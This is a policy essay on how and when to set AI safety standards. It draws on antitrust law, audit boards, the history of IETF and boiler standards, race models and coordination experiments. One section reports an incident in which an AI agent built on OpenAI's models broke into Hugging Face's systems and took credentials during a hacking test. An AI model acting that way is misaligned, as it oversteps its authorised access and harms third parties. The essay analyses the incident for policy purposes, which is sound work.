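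In 2004, Congress also gave some protection to organisations that write standards. They can avoid triple damages if they notify the government and follow an open, balanced process with a right of appeal. The protection does not extend to the companies that take part, and a body controlled by three developers might not qualify.

An industry body without government oversight would have serious trouble enforcing its standards. If it only publishes advice, a careless developer can ignore it. If its members punish that developer, for instance by refusing to rent it computing power, a court may consider this an illegal boycott. The industry could ask Congress for an antitrust exemption, but Congress would have little reason to grant one without putting a public supervisor in charge.

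### Separating the rules from the money

The Council on Foreign Relations paper does not treat these problems as a reason to delay. It proposes splitting the work into three parts, with separate organisations and budgets for each. Specification is deciding what "safe" and "tested" mean, infrastructure is the shared equipment for running tests, and evaluation is applying the tests to a particular model.

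In a test of whether a model helps people make weapons, the specification would set the highest acceptable score. The infrastructure would include the testing software, and the evaluators would run the test and report the result. AI companies could pay for the software, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering consortium that maintains AI benchmarks. They could not fund the process that sets the acceptable score.

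The plan applies its strictest rule to writing specifications, where the rule costs least to follow. This work takes skilled people but little computing power, so taxpayers or charitable foundations could fund it more easily than large-scale testing. Some conflicts of interest would remain, because many of the writers would still come from AI companies or hope to work for them. The writers would also need regular contact with the evaluators, or they might demand tests that nobody can run.

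A president could misuse a publicly funded regulator. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, calls for independent standard-setting and auditing instead of a regulator under White House control. Nguyen, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, thinks self-regulation can be effective but needs the government's collaboration. A board whose members serve fixed terms and whose decisions can be appealed in court could give the public a role without giving the president control.

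### An AI Audit Standards Board

Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* that simply writing more audit standards can do harm, because inconsistent standards multiply and companies ignore them. They propose a permanent AI Audit Standards Board to develop and update audit methods. Audits would cover the whole development process, not only the finished system.

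Financial accounting, one of several industries the paper draws on, shows how such a board can get real power. The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. In the previous year, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned more from Enron for consulting and other services than for auditing. In 2002 Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects audit firms and can fine them or ban them from auditing listed companies. The SEC appoints its members and approves its rules, and companies have to pay for it regardless of its findings.

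A board like this could stop an AI developer from choosing the most lenient auditor, which the Joint Commitment allows. It would do less about a weak safety standard, so it would work best alongside a separate body for specifications.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes two bills in Congress, the MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act, that would rely on independent verification organisations alongside a new regulator in the Commerce Department. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. The FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards, so its verifiers might well use standards written by the industry. A third bill, the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models against standards set by the government.

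## Whether standards are easier to set early

Most of the bodies and bills that would give AI developers a common standard are still plans. Their supporters often add that time is short, because agreement gets harder as an industry matures. That claim rests on three separate reasons:

- Early on, developers have invested little in their own methods, so they have less to undo.
- Fewer companies have money riding on one particular answer.
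- Politicians are paying attention now and may stop.

Any of these could be true without the others, and they imply different deadlines.

### The cost of switching

Suppose four developers each test their models in their own way. A common standard would be worth 2 units to each of them, because customers could compare results and officials would ask for only one set of documents. At the start, each developer has little to replace, so switching costs 1 unit. A few years later, they have built software, trained staff and signed contracts around their own methods, so switching costs between 1 and 4 units.

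| Developer | Cost at the start | Net gain at the start | Cost later | Net gain later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 4 | −2 |

At the start, all four developers would agree to the standard. Later, C and D refuse, and A and B cannot fully compensate them, because A and B gain only 1.5 in total while C and D lose 2.5. The table leaves out effects on the public, so a regulator might still be right to impose the standard later, but C and D would oppose it.

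David Collingridge gave the best-known account of this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, society can change it easily but does not know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so much else depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his cases was lead in petrol, which refineries and engine makers had designed their products around. Collingridge called this a dilemma because it gives reasons both to wait and to hurry.

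Economists use the term path dependence when early choices, including accidental ones, shape later outcomes. Paul David's *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985) gives the typewriter keyboard as an example. Typists learned the QWERTY layout because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought them because typists knew the layout. David argued that this kept a better layout, patented by August Dvorak in 1936, from catching on.

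Brian Arthur showed in a 1989 paper how a technology can become locked in by chance. Suppose half of all buyers value technology X at 10 and technology Y at 8, and the other half value them the other way round. Each earlier buyer of a technology adds 0.5 to its value for the next one. Once X is more than four buyers ahead, even people who prefer Y buy X, so a few early customers have permanently decided the outcome for everyone. A safety test could spread in the same way, because a developer gains more from a test that its rivals and auditors already use.

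Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed the keyboard story in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They found that much of the evidence for Dvorak's layout came from poorly documented US Navy experiments in which Dvorak may have been involved, and that a 1956 government study found no advantage in retraining typists. They also argued more generally that if a better product exists, somebody can make money by helping people switch to it, so costly mistakes should rarely last.

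The argument that companies can profit by moving people to a better standard is stronger for keyboards than for safety standards. A company that sells a faster keyboard can share the gain with its customers. Nobody earns much by moving developers to a stricter safety test, because most of the benefit goes to people who never buy the product. A weak safety test could therefore stay in use longer than a bad keyboard design.

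### When companies joined the internet's committees

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of the technical standards that let computers exchange data. When it began in 1986, most of its members were academic and government researchers, and until 1991 the rules of the publicly funded network barred commercial use. Companies supplied about half of the participants in 1993 and more than 80% by 2001. Microsoft and AOL, for example, both submitted proposals to a committee on instant messaging while competing for that market.

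Simcoe (2010), in *Standard Setting Committees*, studied whether committee members' competing interests slowed agreement. In his model, each member sponsors a design. Everyone gains from a good standard, but the member whose design wins gains more, so a member who is about to lose can hold out in the hope of doing better in the next round. Delays grow as the winner's extra gain grows and as it gets harder to compensate the losers. Some delay is useful because the designs improve while members argue.

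Simcoe collected 2,601 draft documents that IETF committees received between 1993 and 2003. The committees took an average of 774 days to agree on a standard. The average was 490 days for standards submitted in 1993 and 1,002 days for those submitted in 2001. That comparison alone proves little, since later standards may have been more complicated.

The IETF also publishes documents that describe an idea or an experiment without endorsing it. They go through the same review, often in the same committee, but companies have little reason to fight over them. If a slow chairman or a difficult technology were causing the delays, these documents should be delayed as well. Simcoe measured commercial stakes by the share of companies among the organisations on each committee's mailing list. He compared how time to publication varied with that share for 773 standards and 393 other documents.

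Each extra percentage point of company participation widened the gap in completion time between standards and other documents by 7.8 days. Participation rose by about 30 points during the 1990s, so commercial stakes added roughly eight months to the time needed to finish a typical standard. The effect was largest in areas close to users' applications, where companies were inventing most.

For the standards alone, the estimate is smaller, at 4.2 extra days per percentage point, or about four months over the decade. The larger figure assumes that standards would otherwise have followed the trend of the other documents, which took somewhat less time as company participation rose. Both estimates link greater company participation to slower standard-setting, and the effect remained when Simcoe compared documents within the same committee.

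The study supports the argument about commercial interests, but not the idea that agreement gets harder simply because time passes. Standards submitted in 1998 took less time on average than those submitted in 1993. The delay linked to commercial interests was eight months on top of about two years, and the internet still got its standards.

AI safety standards could be harder to agree on than IETF standards. The IETF's members needed a common standard for their products to work together, so even members whose proposals lost had a reason to settle. AI developers can sell their models without using the same safety test. But a safety test is less likely to contain one company's patented technology, so companies would have one less thing to fight over than they did at the IETF.

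A regulator may help when standards committees get stuck. *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) models a committee as a war of attrition in which the most patient side wins. Holding out can reveal who has the better proposal, but it takes so long that choosing at random immediately is sometimes better. The paper also considers letting a neutral party break the deadlock. A regulator with the power to set a deadline could do this even if it knew less than the companies.

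### The case for an early start on AI

Peter Cihon applied this reasoning to AI in *Standards for AI Governance* (2019), before most governments had considered regulating the technology. He warned that work on AI standards was only beginning and might grow more contentious, as telecommunications standards work had. He wanted developers to take part sooner, so that legitimate international ground rules would exist before competition intensified. In an article that July, he described AI as early in its development "and even earlier in its governance".

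Cihon thought standards could require explainability, robustness and designs that fail safely. He expected companies to write product standards without encouragement, because such standards help them sell their products. He did not expect the same of standards for research practices, because customers never see how a laboratory runs its experiments. The leading AI laboratories that worried most about such risks were absent from the standards committees.

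He also argued that a modest early agreement can lead to a stronger one. The Vienna Convention of 1985 gave countries a framework for protecting the ozone layer, and two years later the Montreal Protocol required them to cut the chemicals that damaged it. AI developers might similarly agree first on how to measure a risk and later on how much of it to accept.

Events since 2019 partly support Cihon's argument. International committees have published definitions and methods for assessing robustness, but hardly any pass marks. Commercial rivalry may be part of the reason, but even a committee with no commercial interests would have struggled to set good pass marks early, because AI measurement was immature.

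### What haste can get wrong

Although a standard is easier to set early, the four developers in the table could do better by waiting if they learned enough in the meantime. Suppose that after a few years of research a better standard is worth 3.5 to each of them instead of 2. If all four adopt it at the later costs, they gain 5 in total, compared with 4 at the start. D still loses 0.5 and refuses, so agreement is harder to reach than it was, even though it would be worth more.

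Early AI rules can become outdated quickly. Many laws and bills single out frontier models by the computing power used to train them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes how, in the months after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, much of the progress in AI came from giving models more computing power while they answered questions, not only during training. It also describes how DeepSeek's R1 model showed that developers could reach a given level of performance with less computing power. A threshold based on training compute alone would have started to miss capable models within a year.

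A weak test can also become hard to replace. Developers tune their models to it, auditors build a business around it, and officials like being able to compare scores from year to year. A company that passes comfortably has good reason to oppose a replacement. If a regulator had adopted τ-bench before researchers found its faulty answer keys, some developers would by now be arguing against correcting them.

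Formal revision is also slow, because ISO's five-year cycle delays the new edition and the law may then take longer to adopt it. Meanwhile, a company can truthfully advertise that it meets the official standard. This is worse than having no standard if the test misses the main danger and customers become less cautious.

### The evidence dilemma

AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks arrives slowly and is hard to assess, so policymakers can act too early or too late. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written with guidance from more than 100 independent experts, calls this problem the "evidence dilemma". California designed SB 53 to avoid both errors.

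*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) accepts that precautions based on little evidence are more likely to backfire, but argues against waiting for proof where the harm could be severe. It proposes preparing for some risks now and putting off work on others until there is more evidence about the relevant capabilities. Putting off that work is safe only if researchers can spot a risk before it causes harm, so the approach depends on safety research keeping up with the technology.

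People can also exploit the demand for evidence. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) point to the debates over tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985, when calls for better evidence helped industries delay regulation. Bommasani and colleagues add that tobacco companies suppressed independent research, though they do not claim that AI companies have the same motives. They also note that some harms, such as those from a nuclear explosion, can be predicted without observing them first.

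Casper and colleagues conclude that regulation should first aim to find out more, and they list 15 goals for doing so. This is a good way around much of the dilemma. A duty to report incidents or let outsiders examine a model is useful even if the danger turns out to be small, because officials then have grounds to relax. But such a duty costs money and prevents little harm by itself.

Even a law meant to collect evidence can start by collecting the wrong evidence, and such rules create lasting habits. Ziosi and her co-authors expect California's first choices under SB 53 to shape how the state manages AI risks for years.

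### Standards that can change

Collingridge's answer was to prefer decisions that are easy to correct. There are several ways to make AI standards easier to correct, and each has a weakness.

A review date forces someone to reconsider the standard, but not to change it. The US government adopted the Data Encryption Standard, a method for scrambling data, in 1977 and had to review it every five years. Officials renewed it in 1983, 1988 and 1993. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine that cracked it in 56 hours, and the government withdrew the standard in 2005. An expiry date would be stronger, because the standard would lapse unless officials renewed it. But a developer that disliked the standard could then get rid of it just by blocking the renewal.

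Rules about outcomes last longer than rules about methods. A requirement that an agent fail in fewer than 1% of cases can still apply after developers completely change how they build agents, while a requirement to use a particular training technique cannot. *AI governance and standards* (2025), from the International Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, favours laws that set high-level performance requirements and refer to standards for the technical detail. The law can then stay the same while the standard changes. But companies may have to wait years for the detail, as the delays in Europe show.

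A versioned test suite is a set of tests that its managers replace on a schedule, with a date or number on every result. Europe's car safety programme, Euro NCAP, works roughly like this. In 2005 it gave the Fiat Punto five stars, its top rating. In 2017, after the tests had become much stricter, a Punto that was still on sale got none. The new rating let buyers see that the car had fallen behind, without the need for a new law.

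The same approach would suit testing AI models against attacks, because the results soon go out of date. It would also keep switching costs down, because developers that already share one version would face similar costs in moving to the next. But whoever controls the updates has a lot of power. Companies could weaken a test one version at a time, and a regulator could tighten it without the scrutiny that a new law would get. Bommasani and colleagues want governments to be able to replace the measure as well as the number attached to it, so the managers of a test suite would need to publish reasons for their larger changes and allow appeals against them.

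### Political attention after the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an AI agent had broken into part of its systems. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agent accessed a limited set of internal data and several credentials, but the company found no sign of tampering with its public models. Five days later OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that its own models were responsible, during an internal test of their hacking ability, and called the incident unprecedented.

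Within two days, House members had unveiled a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, 2026). In September, senators of both parties demanded information from OpenAI (ABC News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*, 2026). The resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that the race to build self-improving models could end in human extinction, added to the pressure for legislation. LaCasse, in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, cites reports that the resignation was the main motive for talks on a bipartisan safety bill.

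Lehane argues in OpenAI's 9 September essay on the "policy window" that governments have limited time to set up lasting safeguards before AI capabilities outpace the institutions meant to govern them. He expects models from around the world, including open ones, to approach the abilities of today's leading models. He therefore prefers a "bias toward meaningful action over policy perfection", with requirements that change as the technology does, and wanted Congress to act before it adjourned.

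The essay came from OpenAI, which was under investigation for its own models' conduct and may have hoped to influence rules it could no longer avoid. But OpenAI also endorsed four specific bills in California, including some it had previously declined to support, and said the recent jump in capabilities had changed its mind.

Congress moved more slowly. On 16 September, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described the chance of action before the November elections as "essentially shut". By 29 September the bipartisan talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). One of the disagreements surfaced at a Senate hearing the next day, where senators split over whether slowing AI would give China the lead (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

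Only about eleven weeks had passed since Hugging Face disclosed the breach. ISO's three ballots alone take eight months, so no standards body could have written an AI safety standard while Congress was paying attention. In that time, legislators can give somebody the job of producing a standard and the power to enforce it.

A burst of attention after the breach produced new laws in California. By 10 September, Governor Newsom had signed two of the bills that OpenAI supported. LaCasse reports that SB 813 requires a state agency to designate, by January 2028, independent organisations to assess frontier models. AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors by January 2029. The work of checking models will therefore start long after most people have forgotten the breach.

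The opportunity for federal legislation also reopened. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports that three members of the House were forming a caucus on AI safety by December, and cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91% of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI. Attention seems to rise after each incident and then fall, which is a weaker reason to hurry than if the opportunity were closing permanently. Legislating when attention is high can also skew the rules towards the latest scare. A law written in the weeks after a hacking incident may include detailed rules on shutdown switches but none on whether a bank can explain its refusals.

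### Standards that came after accidents

Some industries have agreed on standards very late, usually after a disaster. American factories had used steam boilers for most of a century when one exploded at the Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, on 20 March 1905, killing 58 people. Massachusetts passed a boiler inspection law in 1907, and a state board wrote detailed rules. Other states began to write their own, so a boiler could be legal in one state and illegal in another. In 1911 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers set up a committee to draft a single code, and the committee finished it in 1914. Many states later made the code law.

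By then boiler makers had large investments and settled designs, so switching costs should have made it hard to get them to adopt one standard. But the explosion made doing nothing unacceptable, and conflicting state rules made it harder to go without a shared standard. Engineers also knew far more about why boilers failed than they had decades earlier, which helped them write a good code. AI developers now face similar but milder pressure from state rules in California, New York and Illinois.

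The boiler code shows that late agreement is possible, but nobody wrote it until people had died. Relying on accidents also assumes that the first serious one will be small enough to learn from. The Hugging Face incident was, and so were boiler explosions, which each destroyed one building, but an epidemic that someone started with a model's help might not be.

### Whether it is still early for AI

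Developers probably still have fairly little to undo to adopt a shared standard. They often rewrite their own safety frameworks, and they replace their models within months. OpenAI went from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6.2 Astra between June and November 2026, so a new testing requirement could apply to the next model without anyone having to rebuild an old one. Requirements that affect how developers build a model are more urgent. For example, a requirement that models produce written reasoning people can read and check will be much easier to adopt before developers move to designs without it.

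It is too late to write the main AI safety standards before commercial interests are involved, though the stakes could still rise. The IETF settled many of its basic protocols while researchers still dominated the committees, but AI developers already earn billions of dollars and lobby over which models the rules should cover. By early 2025, companies and consultancies supplied most members of the European committee on AI standards.

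Knowledge about AI safety is still at an early stage. Testers can measure how often an agent fails at ordinary tasks, but they cannot predict how well a model will withstand attacks that nobody has invented yet. As a result, nobody yet knows what some of the most important rules should require, even though companies already have a lot to lose from a rule.

Different parts of a standard should follow different timetables. Definitions, record-keeping, incident reporting and access for outside testers should be set early, because they depend little on future discoveries and delay gives each company more time to build its own incompatible version. Pass marks for narrow uses, such as prescribing acne cream, can follow as soon as there are enough cases. A permanent limit on how often attacks may succeed against a general-purpose model should wait, with tests that carry a date used in the meantime.

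## Why more developers make agreement harder

One reason to settle standards early is that there may be more developers later, and five companies can usually agree faster than fifty. The strength of this argument depends on how many developers the law requires a standard to cover.

### Who the thresholds cover

Most legal thresholds for frontier developers are based on the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic, used to train a model. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold for systemic risk at 10²⁵ FLOP. The threshold in California's SB 53 is ten times higher. Anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP is a frontier developer, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. Computation used for later fine-tuning counts towards the total. New York uses the same thresholds as California, as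 shown in Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026).

SB 53 also has a revenue test. Most of its duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. According to the California State Assembly analysis, an earlier version of the bill set the threshold at $100 million. A start-up with a frontier model and $200 million in revenue would have had the full set of duties under that version, but has only a few under the final law.

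Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that SB 53 covers about five to eight companies. It also states that no current model reaches 10²⁶ FLOP, but Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimates that xAI's Grok-3 used 4.6 × 10²⁶. Grok-3 came out seven months before Governor Newsom signed the law.

A developer below the threshold can still be a concern. Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out that DeepSeek's latest models fell below 10²⁶ FLOP when SB 53 became law. Yet CAISI's tests had found them far easier to hijack than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. California will review the thresholds yearly starting in 2027.

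### How many developers there are

By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 models above the European threshold.

| Country | Models above 10²⁵ FLOP | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 26 | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI, Meta, Inflection, Nvidia |
| China | 4 | Zhipu AI, ByteDance, Huawei |
| France | 2 | Mistral |
| Saudi Arabia | 1 | Aramco |

The first model above the line was OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, and the total reached 33 in a little over two years. Many of the estimates are rough, and another 22 models may have been above the line. Only Grok-3 and, more speculatively, Claude Opus 4 had passed the Californian threshold.

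Counting models overstates the number of parties to an agreement. The 33 models came from only 12 developers, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of the models.

The same caution applies to forecasts. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) predicted about 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. For the European threshold, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* predicted 103 to 306 models by the end of 2028. The totals rise quickly largely because training runs keep growing while each threshold stays fixed. In a typical year since 2010, only three models have used more than a tenth of the computation of the largest training run, and Epoch AI expects about 11 in 2030.

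The number of notable models of any size fell from 119 in 2023 to 98 in 2024 and 95 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, which uses Epoch AI's data. American organisations produced 50 of the 2025 models, Chinese ones 30 and South Korean ones 5. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba together produced 42.

The trend for each country is harder to establish because Epoch AI keeps adding older models to its database, so figures from different editions of the index are not comparable. A summary from Fudan University gives earlier counts of 61 American and 15 Chinese models for 2023, and 40 and 15 for 2024. Stanford HAI reports that releases fell in every major region in 2025, although China's output appears to have doubled that year if its 2025 count is compared with the earlier figures.

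### The frontier and the developers a year behind it

A "handful" of companies build the most powerful systems, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. SB 53 covers five to eight companies, which is a reasonable estimate of that number but may be slightly high.

More developers are close behind the leaders. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that the best open-weight model at cyber tasks, GLM-5.3 from Zhipu AI (now called Z.ai), was as good as the best closed models had been six or seven months earlier. In a broader comparison in March 2026, the top American model led the top Chinese one by only 2.7%, according to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026).

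Computing power gives another estimate of how far other developers are behind the leader. The computing power used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, a developer with a fifth of the leader's computing power is a year behind, and one with a tenth is about 17 months behind. Better methods can close part of the gap without more computing power.

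Nobody publishes a count of developers within a year of the frontier, but a dozen or so is a fair guess. Epoch AI refers to six leading Chinese AI companies, and adding these to the companies that SB 53 covers gives 11 to 14. Some of the Chinese companies may be more than a year behind, and a few other companies, such as Mistral, may belong on the list.

The dozen developers are very unequal. China's six leading companies together earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do. Poleg's chart of Epoch AI's data shows that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated computation used for frontier models. An agreement among frontier developers would need fewer than ten companies, mostly in one country. Including every developer within a year of the frontier would add only a few more, but several would be in a rival country.

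### Olson's argument

The economist Mancur Olson gave the classic reason to expect larger groups to have trouble cooperating. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), he argued that people with a common interest often fail to act on it because, when everyone benefits whether or not they help, each member would rather leave the work to the others.

Suppose a shared set of safety tests costs 10 units to build and would save the industry 40 by preventing accidents that damage public trust. If the industry has two equal developers, each saves 20, so either would gain by building the tests alone. If it has ten, each saves only 4, so none would pay 10 to build the tests alone. They could split the cost and pay 1 each, but somebody has to organise that, and each developer does better if the other nine pay. Olson added that organising costs rise with the size of the group, and that in a small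 group everyone notices who has not contributed.

The result changes if the developers are unequal. If one of the ten gets half the benefit, it saves 20, so it builds the tests itself and the other nine use them for free. Olson called a group like this "privileged" and observed that its small members tend to exploit the large one. Frontier AI is closer to this case than to ten equal companies.

The example assumes the total benefit is fixed, so each newcomer reduces everyone else's share. The sociologists Pamela Oliver and Gerald Marwell challenged this assumption in 1988. Some goods cost the same to provide however many people use them, and one person's use doesn't reduce another's. A larger group may be more likely to provide such a good, because it has more members who might pay for it. A published safety test is a good of this kind, but holding back an unsafe model is different because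 every additional developer has to accept the loss itself. Olson's argument therefore applies less strongly to writing a standard than to obeying one.

Groups can also set up an institution that makes members cooperate, and small groups in the laboratory benefit from being able to do so. Detemple and Kosfeld report in *The detrimental effect of group size on institution formation* that larger groups find it harder to create one. If the same is true of companies, then as the number of developers grows, they would find it harder both to create their own enforcement body and to cooperate without one.

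### A race with many teams

In Olson's argument, developers leave the work to others. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a different danger, in which each extra competitor gives the others a reason to take less care. It models n teams racing to build the first very powerful AI.

1. Each team has a random level of capability, anywhere between 0 and μ.
2. It chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety.
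3. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins.
4. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
5. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely.

The letter e stands for enmity, which ranges from 0, where a team does not mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. Capabilities range from 0 to μ, so μ determines how much capability matters. Cutting corners can raise a team's score by at most 1, which makes little difference when μ is 10 but a large difference when μ is 1.

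Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. They all choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, so the team gains εse/μ. But it might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely for nothing, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

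s = μ/(en)

If μ is at least en, every team chooses complete safety. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), which rises with every extra team. A team in a crowded race is unlikely to win, so it has less reason to worry about what its own AI would do, while the advantage from cutting corners stays the same.

Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens when each team knows only its own capability and when every team knows everyone's. The table gives the chance of disaster under their formulas when μ is 2 and e is 1.

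| Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 10 | 80% | 82% | 82% |

Information about capabilities makes a big difference to the risk with two teams and almost none with ten. Lowering enmity between teams helps more when there are many of them. If enmity (e) falls to 0.5 and no team knows any team's capability, including its own, the risk with five teams drops from 60% to 20%.

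Extra teams can sometimes reduce the danger. When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take risks and strong ones are careful, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more competitors. If μ is 5 and e is 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1.3%. But with ten teams, the same formulas give 17%, because the larger field leads even fairly strong teams to take risks. The exception therefore matters little if the number of developers keeps rising.

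The finding that information increases risk concerns what teams know about one another's capability, which developers already advertise through benchmark scores. Safety standards mainly require developers to disclose their precautions, so the finding is a weak argument against transparency.

The model greatly simplifies a real industry by assuming that one team wins everything, the race happens only once, and a newcomer has as good a chance as anyone else. A small company two years behind the leaders would not affect the race as such a newcomer does, so n is best understood as the number of serious contenders. The model also doesn't let teams make agreements, so it can explain why a crowded race has a greater need for a common standard, but not whether the contenders would accept one.

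In *Artificial intelligence development races in heterogeneous settings* (2022), Theodor Cimpeanu and colleagues simulated developers who choose between safe and unsafe development and tend to copy others who do better. When a few developers had far more connections than the rest, private and public interests conflicted less than in a uniform population, and there was less need for regulation. They suggest that a regulator could influence everyone by concentrating on a well-connected minority. Although the result comes from a simulation, it supports the view that the number of developers matters less when a few of them lead.

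### Students in pairs and in large groups

Even people who all want the same outcome can find it hard to reach in a large group. The economists van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, had students repeatedly choose a number from 1 to 7 without talking to one another. The number stood for effort. Each student's payment depended on that choice and on the lowest number anyone in the group had chosen:

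payment = $0.60 + $0.20 × lowest number − $0.10 × own number

Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, sets out the full range of payments, including these.

| Own number | Lowest in the group is 7 | Lowest is 4 | Lowest is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | $1.30 | $0.70 | $0.10 |
| 4 | – | $1.00 | $0.40 |
| 1 | – | – | $0.70 |

The players all do best if they all choose 7, and none of them can then gain by choosing anything else. The game is a version of the Stag Hunt with more players and more choices, so the only obstacle is doubt about what the other players will choose.

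In a large group, a little doubt about the others can be enough to make 1 the better choice. Suppose a student thinks each of the others has a 95% chance of choosing 7 and will otherwise choose 1. Choosing 7 is better than choosing 1 only if the chance that all the others choose 7 is above one half. With one partner that chance is 95%, but with 14 others it is about 49%, so the student should choose 1.

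The students behaved much as this calculation suggests. Weber's summary of the results in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* shows that 12 of the 14 fixed pairs reached the best outcome. In all seven groups of 14 to 16, the lowest number was 1 in every round after the third. Crawford reports that when the researchers temporarily removed the cost of choosing a high number, 96% of students were choosing 7 by the fifth round. Once the cost returned, 84% dropped to 1 within five rounds, despite their earlier success in coordinating on 7.

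Weber's summary also includes later experiments, in which groups much smaller than 14 often failed to coordinate. Among 27 groups of three, only 18% had a lowest number of 7 in the fifth round, while 37% had a lowest number of 1. Among ten groups of six, 80% had a lowest number of 1. If AI developers behaved like these students, even the few companies at the frontier would be too many to coordinate reliably.

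There are good reasons to think AI developers would do better. In *When and Why?* (2006), Devetag and Ortmann reviewed the research and concluded that coordination failures are probably the exception, both in the laboratory and outside it. Other researchers replicated the collapse in coordination in groups of 6 to 14, but players did better when the best outcome paid more or the game lasted longer. Two-way communication eliminated the failure in a related two-player game. AI developers can talk to one another, though Weber notes that large groups still struggle when their members can communicate.

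The payment rule also exaggerates how much one careless company can undermine the others' efforts. In the experiment, a single choice of 1 wastes everyone else's effort. An accident at one AI developer could damage public trust in all of them, but a careful developer would still have prevented accidents of its own.

Weber found that a large group can cooperate if it starts with two players and slowly grows to 12. When the newcomers had seen the results of earlier rounds, several groups kept their lowest number above 1, and some kept it at 7. No group that began with 12 players did this, nor did any group whose newcomers didn't know its history. The economist Riedl and colleagues found that groups of any size reached the best outcome if members could choose whom to play with, because careful players excluded careless ones until those players improved.

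Both results favour starting an agreement among a few frontier developers and admitting others later. But unlike the later entrants in Weber's experiment, a developer that joins a safety standard after its rivals have written it may have old testing methods to replace and a reason to prefer a different rule.

### If each developer accepts with probability 0.9

If each developer accepts a proposed standard with probability 0.9, regardless of what the others do, the probability that all n accept is 0.9ⁿ. This is about 73% for three developers, 35% for ten and 12% for twenty. On these assumptions, even a standard that almost every developer likes would very likely fail to win over every developer in a large industry.

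The arithmetic is correct, but developers don't decide independently. They share many customers, investors and regulators, and they watch one another. For example, there might be an 80% chance that a large buyer will insist on the standard, in which case every developer accepts. Otherwise, each developer independently accepts with probability one half. Each still has a 90% chance of accepting overall, but the probability that all twenty accept is now about 80%.

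Links between developers can also make agreement harder, as with the clauses that tie Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards to their rivals' conduct. If enough developers agree only on the condition that everyone else does, one refusal can undo several agreements.

Unanimity is seldom necessary either. ISO does not require it, and a legislature can impose a standard even if every company objects. The last column of the table shows the probability that at least four-fifths of developers accept, again assuming that they decide independently.

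| Developers | All accept, deciding independently | All accept, with the large buyer | At least four-fifths accept, deciding independently |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 73% | 83% | 73% |
| 10 | 35% | 80% | 93% |
| 20 | 12% | 80% | 96% |

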